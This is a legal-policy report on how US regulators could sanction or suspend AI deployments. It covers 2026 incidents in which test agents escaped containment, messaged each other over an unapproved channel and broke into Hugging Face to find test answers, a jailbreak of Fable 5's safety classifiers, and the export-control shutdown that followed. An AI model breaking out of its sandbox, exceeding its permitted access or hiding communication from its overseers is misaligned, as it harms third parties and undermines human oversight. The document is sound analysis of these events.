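# How Regulators Could Sanction or Ban Reckless AI Deployment by Large Technology Companies: Legal Options and Precedents

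## What counts as a sanction or a ban, and when is an AI deployment reckless?

In US administrative law, a sanction is any penalty or restriction that a government agency imposes on a person or company. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that sets the ground rules for federal agencies, lists fines, prohibitions and the seizure of property as sanctions. The list, as published by LSU Law, also includes the suspension or revocation of a license and "other compulsory or restrictive action", so almost anything an agency forces on a company counts. A ban is narrower, and for artificial intelligence it usually means a deployment ban, which is an order that forbids a company from offering a model to all users or to some class of users.

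The companies with the most at stake develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best known. No federal agency has general authority over these models. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) noted in August that the main AI-specific law Congress has passed, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images published without consent. An official who wants to stop a model therefore has to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as controlling exports or protecting consumers.

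### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had escaped the closed environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were searching for the answers to the test, and no person had told them to break in. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The agents (models that take actions through software on their own) ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

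Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, left the machines connected to the internet, although the models were told there was no connection. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody at either firm noticed until July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed either.

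Meta followed on August 5, blaming a misconfiguration by the same outside firm (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). At about the same time, OpenAI and the British government's AI safety institute disclosed further escapes (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior, according to Mills (*Scoop*, 2026). But some of these episodes came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, some were failed attempts, and most had no known victim. The incidents have since led to a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, questions from European regulators and a shutdown bill in Congress.

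### The measures, from mildest to harshest

A government that wanted to respond to such an incident could choose among roughly eight measures.

| Measure | What the company must do | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Hand over documents or answer questions | Nothing |
| Civil penalty | Pay a fine, without a criminal conviction | It stays in use |
| Consent order | Keep to conditions it accepted in a binding settlement, often without admitting wrongdoing | It runs under those conditions |
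| Suspension order | Stop for a time | It goes offline until a date passes or the company meets stated conditions |
| Recall | Withdraw or repair a product already in use | It returns in altered form, or not at all |
| Loss of license | Cease an activity that needs government permission | It stays offline unless the company regains the license |
| Model deletion | Destroy a model built from unlawfully obtained or used data | It no longer exists |
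| Limits on the whole company | Fix stated failings before it may grow or expand | Every product may come under the limit |

The order is only approximate. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might well prefer a large fine to a month without its main product. A recall is also less severe for software than for cars, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once.

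So far, officials have mostly asked for information. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach, and more than a dozen state attorneys general had already asked the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena is compulsory and a court can enforce it, while a letter from one member of Congress can look much the same but has no such force. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta eighteen questions about its incident, including who may approve a test with reduced safeguards, whether anyone watched it live, and whether any Meta model had done this before. Meta was free to ignore the senator's deadline, though an investigator with subpoena power would want the same answers.

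### Where a measure can bite

A measure can apply at four points in a model's life, and much depends on which one the law reaches.

The earliest stage at which a regulator could intervene is training, where an order stops a model from being created or made more capable. Governments already have an example of such a halt. OpenAI told Mills in September that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. However, the company made that decision itself and could end the pause when it chose.

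The next stage is use inside the company, for research, coding or testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to run stronger versions internally than the public gets, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face breach happened at this stage. A deployment ban would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI was not offering it to anyone. Such a model can still be taken out of use. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access.

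Most people use a model later, through an app or a programming interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it. Suspension orders work best at this stage because the model stays on machines that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can switch it off within hours, either for everyone or for users in one country.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer has posted them for download, a regulator can order the developer not to post them again and can perhaps make hosting sites take them down, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Any effective restriction on open weights therefore has to come before release.

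### Statutes, rules, orders and injunctions

An agency has no general power to stop things it considers dangerous. *Major questions about the Major Questions Doctrine* (Somin, 2022) draws that lesson from the Supreme Court's 2022 decision on a federal workplace rule that called for vaccination or testing against COVID-19. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which issued the rule, is "a creature of statute" and has only the authority that Congress gave it. The Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it grants powers of vast economic and political significance. Presidents face a similar limit. In Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, the President told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but a statute from the 1980s defines the crime.

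Within its statute, an agency can usually act by rule or by order. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* includes both in its definition of "agency action", along with licenses and sanctions. A rule binds everyone in a class, and the agency normally has to publish a draft and consider comments first, which can take years. An order binds a named company and rests on findings about that company, so it can come faster, but the company can contest the findings. An injunction comes from a judge, after the agency, a state or an injured party sues and persuades the court. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt.

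In response to the July incident, a regulator might issue a rule setting containment standards for every developer that tests hacking ability, or an order requiring OpenAI alone to suspend those tests until it had repaired its environment. A court might impose the same suspension by injunction if a state attorney general or Hugging Face asked for it. Each of these would need a law that covers testing inside a company.

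### Recklessness, negligence and strict liability

People often call these tests reckless, a word with a fairly exact legal meaning. The Supreme Court set it out in *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 case about violent crime. Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion, excerpted in the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021), took the definition from the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly deviates from accepted standards. A dissent in the same case gives the example of a driver who speeds through a neighborhood at 80 miles per hour and hits a child. The driver did not want to hurt anyone and did not know it would happen, but knew of the risk and drove on.

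Unlike a reckless person, a negligent person was not aware of the risk but should have been, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Borden*. That is the criminal definition; in ordinary civil suits, failing to take reasonable care is enough. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm is liable regardless of how careful they were. Civil courts also define recklessness more loosely than criminal courts do. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court described the civil definition as including risks so obvious that a person should have known of them.

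Under the criminal definition, the case against OpenAI depends on what its staff knew before the breach. Arnold and Llerena asked in July whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company. On August 26, a technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described those incidents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents through an unapproved channel. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same channel, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

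The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company "knew in late May". OpenAI says that one team had seen the behavior, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. It concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have prompted an earlier response. Both accounts fit the same dates, but The Next Web's is closer to describing recklessness and OpenAI's to describing negligence. The decision of June 27 looks like the worst fact for OpenAI, since people examined a warning and chose to continue. But it would amount to conscious disregard only if they understood that outsiders might get hurt, and the published accounts do not establish whether they did. The July repairs are evidence that the company took care, but also proof that it had notice.

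OpenAI has real arguments on the other elements. It meant to keep the models off the internet. It switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous, and Anthropic tests without its usual safeguards for the same reason, so it is hard to call the practice a gross deviation from industry norms. Knowing a model's abilities before release is also obviously valuable, which bears on whether the risk was justifiable. Arnold and Llerena, who are critical of the reporting laws, still find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected the escape. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but recklessness does not require malice.

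Anthropic's case looks more like negligence. Its staff did not know the connection was open, and the company itself listed precautions that would have exposed the problem sooner, including checking every route to the internet and watching the tests as they ran. The same mistake would look worse today. Lawyers quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect more frequent incidents to make it easier to argue that the harm was foreseeable, and a company that has read about escapes at its competitors will struggle to claim it was unaware of the risk. OpenAI has called the July breach a "warning shot", a phrase that a plaintiff in a later case will probably quote.

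Under strict liability, none of this history would matter, and all three companies would owe their victims compensation. Porcaro favors moving toward strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. The label "ultrahazardous" traditionally covers activities such as blasting, where taking care is no defense. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to go that far under current law if they see AI as socially useful. For now, most victims would have to prove negligence.

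### Where recklessness matters

According to Just Security, recklessness matters most in criminal law, which generally requires a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act. The most likely charge is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and recklessly cause damage as a result. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some outside connection could meet that standard. They cite a 1991 appeal that upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction.

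The weak point is the word "intentionally". The damage need only be reckless, but the entry must be intentional, and no human at OpenAI is known to have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. The programmer in the 1991 case released his program onto other people's computers on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained. No court has yet decided whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks in. The gap may be wider in Britain. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, questions whether recklessly releasing a harmful system is an offense there at all.

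Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and why, since a documented risk analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. But the record would also prove that the company knew of the risk, so it protects only a company whose precautions were reasonable.

Outside criminal law, recklessness mostly affects how much a company has to pay. Many states allow punitive damages, which are added to compensation as punishment, only if the conduct was reckless or worse. Regulators also often set higher fines for deliberate or reckless violations than for honest mistakes.

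Most powers to stop a product do not require proof that the company was reckless. Under US consumer law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, regardless of what the company knew or intended. A recall usually depends on whether the product is defective or dangerous, and a license on whether its holder still meets the conditions. An official who wanted to halt OpenAI's tests in early July would not have needed to prove what anyone there was thinking, but would have had more trouble finding a statute that covered an experiment inside the company. Arnold and Llerena concluded that even the state laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents arguably did not cover this one, because most of the laws' categories apply only after deaths, injuries or very large losses.

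## How did the US government take two Anthropic models offline in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to force two of Anthropic's newest models off the market for about two and a half weeks. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order effectively suspended the models, although Congress wrote the law to stop sensitive goods and know-how from leaving the country.

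### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer. Because it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which was for everyone else, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

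The company said at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, or ways around these safeguards. It expected most to be narrow, unlocking one particular behavior. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole range of dangerous abilities, would be far more serious. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding one.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs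 on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reason for the restriction and set no end date.

The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it covered foreign persons inside the United States. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including students, visitors and visa holders, and some of Anthropic's own engineers. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that customers sign up with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone's access to the two models before midnight and kept its older models online.

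In theory, Anthropic could have applied for licenses through the same online portal that other exporters use. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* describes the procedure. That system suits a manufacturer with a known buyer, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users.

### Two accounts of the facts

On the day of the order, an administration official told Mills that another company had jailbroken Mythos and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein quotes. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that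 Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He also said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, calls the affair a misunderstanding. The company said that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. By June 30 it had tested the Amazon findings on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail it had left out on June 12.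 All eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration.

The public evidence on severity favors Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. A security researcher who reviewed the findings described them as work that defenders do every day, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government may have better evidence that it cannot release, but outsiders cannot assess it.

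The administration's claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to dismiss. Neither of the company's two statements mentions or denies a request to fix or withdraw the model. If officials did ask first, the order looks more like the last resort that Sacks described. But they may have asked without explaining what was wrong, as Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence might suggest, which would make a refusal easier to understand.

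The government may also have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

Some observers suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The government had also put pressure on OpenAI, subjecting one of its models to reviews that the company called unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

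### How the models came back

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. Sources told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept a low profile to reduce friction. The company had strong reasons to settle, as it had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier at a valuation above $900 billion.

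On June 26, Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. Commerce could name and vet the users of Mythos, but not the general public.

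Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic, working with the government, had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and those requests go to an older model.

Anthropic made four public commitments to the government:

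- Government evaluators will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will assign dedicated teams and computing power to joint research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors toward a shared, voluntary security standard.

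Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. None of it was in a binding consent order, so if Anthropic backs out, the government's main recourse may be another letter. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

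### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to control exports of civilian technology that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS usually works from a public list that exporters check to see whether an item needs a license for a given country. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Biden administration rule would have added the weights of advanced models to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. When Fable came out, access to it required no export license.

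BIS can also control an unlisted item because of who might use it. Lutnick cited one such provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. Its first paragraph, which PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* reproduces, forbids unlicensed exports when the exporter knows that the item is for a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries. BIS names Burma, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with two groups of countries under especially strict controls. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell an exporter that a license is now necessary if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a user, regardless of what the exporter knows.

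The notice that does this is an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to one company and which takes effect without the usual public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic order covered every foreign person in the world, a breadth the article calls unprecedented.

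Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used it against a commercially available AI model.

The two provisions fit the order awkwardly. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it odd to use a rule about military intelligence in a handful of countries to restrict Canadians and Germans. Commerce could answer that a narrower order would have failed because anyone in Beijing can pose online as a customer in Toronto. Lutnick's second letter referred to "diversion risks", which suggests that Commerce had something like this in mind. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any online service. The application rules also seem a poor fit, because BIS requires an applicant under § 744.22 to supply all it knows about the military-intelligence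 user, and Anthropic presumably knew of none.

### What would count as exporting a model?

Even a valid license requirement applies only when a company exports something. A company exports an item by sending it out of the country. It makes a "deemed export" by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Whether the requirement applies to a model therefore depends on which part of the model Commerce claims to control.

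**Weights** are the best fit, in Rozenshtein's view, because they are the technology itself. Anthropic would export them if it copied them to a computer abroad, and would probably make a deemed export if it gave a foreign engineer in San Francisco direct access to them. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left Fable online and affected only the company's foreign staff, possibly including people it needed to repair the safeguards.

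The rule on deemed exports explicitly covers source code, so showing a foreign employee a model's controlled code would count as a deemed export. Customers do not see that code. The rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. A company might argue that weights are just as unreadable and deserve the same exemption, but Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat access to weights as a probable release.

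**Individual outputs.** The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer from Fable could therefore itself be controlled technology. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick imposed a license requirement on the models, never mentioned outputs and did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone build. The theory also covers only a tiny share of what people ask a chatbot. To justify a ban on every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which is the factual point the two sides dispute.

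The June order depended on the theory that **remote access** to a model is an export, which is the weakest of the four theories. A remote user sends a question and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) noted in January that BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

Commerce's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Commerce could argue that access amounts to release if it lets a rival copy the model's abilities. Anthropic could not easily dismiss this danger, since it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have distilled its models. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though skilled programmers can laboriously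 reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable a release.

That reply seems strong for foreign users inside the United States, whom the deemed export rule covers. For users abroad, Commerce could rely on the separate ban on sending an item out of the country, but it would have to identify what Anthropic had sent other than the answers. Distillation also takes an enormous number of queries, so the risk of distillation might justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it is a poor reason to cut off a user abroad who asks Fable to proofread a letter.

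Anthropic had another possible defense, because the regulations exempt software already widely available to the public. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this defense is plausible, but it is in tension with the company's best argument. If using Fable reveals nothing about the underlying software, it is hard to see how offering Fable to the public could have published that software.

Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", which supporters of the order could fairly cite. But he was writing on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he already thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Both accept that export law can cover a model's weights, but doubt that it covers a customer using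 the model through a browser.

### Challenges in court and in Congress

A customer challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a US company whose legal software relied on Fable, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company has developers in Canada who had lost access, and that it argued no export classification covers a cloud-hosted model. Legion also accused the government of exceeding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026). *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to throw out the order and planned to seek an injunction.

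Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on these claims. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the suit was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". A suspension that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful, which leaves the legal theory available for future use.

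On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions and a deadline of June 26. They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published the letter in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*. It is unclear whether Commerce replied.

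In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, he said, but "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval.

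Kessler's explanation compared "is informed" letters with ordinary license applications and did not answer the House members' question about § 4817. They wrote that § 4817 requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. If § 744.22 is enough to support the order by itself, the omission may not matter, but if Commerce also needed § 4817, it may have skipped a required step.

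A bill already before Congress could settle the dispute over remote access. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Its main aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the internet to rent advanced chips they may not buy, but the House text covers much more than chips. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including the internet, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that this could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would extend licensing and penalties to such access, including access that a company permits through recklessness or negligence. If it had been law in June, Commerce would have had a much easier case.

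The Senate version would have helped much less. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, it covers only items on the control list, users connected with countries of concern such as China, and cloud infrastructure (rented computing power). Fable was a finished software service with users from everywhere. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the House bill as pending in the Senate Banking Committee, so the law has not changed.

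Critics of the June order treat the bill as an admission that BIS lacks this power. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which endorsed the bill while Fable was offline, supports that reading by saying that the bill "closes a dangerous loophole". The inference is fair but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* refers to clarifying BIS's authority.

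### What the order achieved and cost

Anthropic took both models down within seven hours of receiving the letter. An agency that had to write a rule or go to court could hardly have acted as fast. The order also led Anthropic to block the reported bypass, promise the government earlier access to its models and begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. How much these steps improved safety depends on whose account of the bypass is right. Anthropic says the new classifier blocked a capability that was freely available elsewhere, while in Sacks's account it blocked access to a weapon.

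But the order worked as a complete ban only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. The rules never applied to American users, though an American hacker could also misuse a model. A company that checked its users' nationality could have kept Fable running for most of its US customers, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider such controls. If developers follow that advice, a second order of this kind would be a weaker tool against a dangerous model.

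Commerce did not publish either letter, and the public learned their contents from reporters. The secrecy also left other developers with no way to find out what was wrong with Fable or how to avoid the same treatment. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that heard Kessler, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone.

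The missing standard is probably the most serious defect. Hoefer describes two standards that Commerce might have adopted. It could restrict a model only if the model gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous capability. The first standard keeps controls rare, but they may come too late, since nobody can take back a capability that has spread. The second is easier to administer but would cover nearly every frontier model. If Anthropic's comparisons are correct, the first would have allowed Fable to stay online, and the second would have required taking GPT-5.5 offline as well. Commerce has not said which standard it used, and its treatment of the two companies does not match either very well.

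Security professionals lost a tool they were using to find and repair flaws. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allied countries' cyber capabilities, and the partial release on June 26 restored Mythos only to US institutions. The researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings said that if national defense was the goal, the government had "scored an own goal". The administration could defend the short interruption by showing that attackers would have gained more than defenders from continued access, but it has not published evidence of this.

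Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut off an American model overnight. The R Street Institute called the order an effective advertisement for countries to build their own systems, and the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment encouraged buyers to look for other suppliers. He also thinks loose controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and does not claim to know the right balance. These are predictions and analogies, and it is too early to say how many customers have switched.

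The order may have its most lasting effect on other companies. A separate executive order from early June asks developers to voluntarily let the government test their models before release. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would happen if the next laboratory declined. Kessler said that developers who stay outside the voluntary process now understand that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

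## Which other national security powers could be used against an AI company?

The June export order was the government's second national security measure against Anthropic in 2026. In March the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had declared the company a supply-chain risk and excluded its Claude models from military work. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and two courts have since reached opposite results. Officials could also consider the Commerce Department's authority over technology from foreign adversaries, the president's emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act. None of these five powers clearly allows the government to take a US company's model away from the American public.

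| Power | Whom it reaches | What the government must find | Could it halt a US company's public product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers to military national security systems | An adversary may sabotage or subvert the system, and milder measures are not reasonably available | No |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Suppliers of information technology to federal agencies, including subcontractors | Any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate the product, and milder measures are not reasonably available | No |
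| Rules on foreign adversaries' technology | Products from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct | The product poses an undue or unacceptable risk | Not if the product is American |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest | A declared emergency over a threat that is largely foreign | Only its foreign dealings, with an exemption for information |
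| Defense Production Act | Companies that can supply what national defense needs | The order is necessary or appropriate for national defense | Only as a side effect |

### How a contract dispute became a national security case

The background in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is mostly undisputed. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

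The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and had told the Pentagon it did not object to that use.

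On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on social media and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

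### The two supply-chain-risk statutes

The formal letters, dated March 3, relied on separate laws. Congress passed the first, § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military networks. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier from contracts for those systems, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

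The second, § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and covers ordinary information technology as well as national security systems. An agency normally must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but it can act first if national security is urgently at stake. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review the decision. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute, in September 2025.

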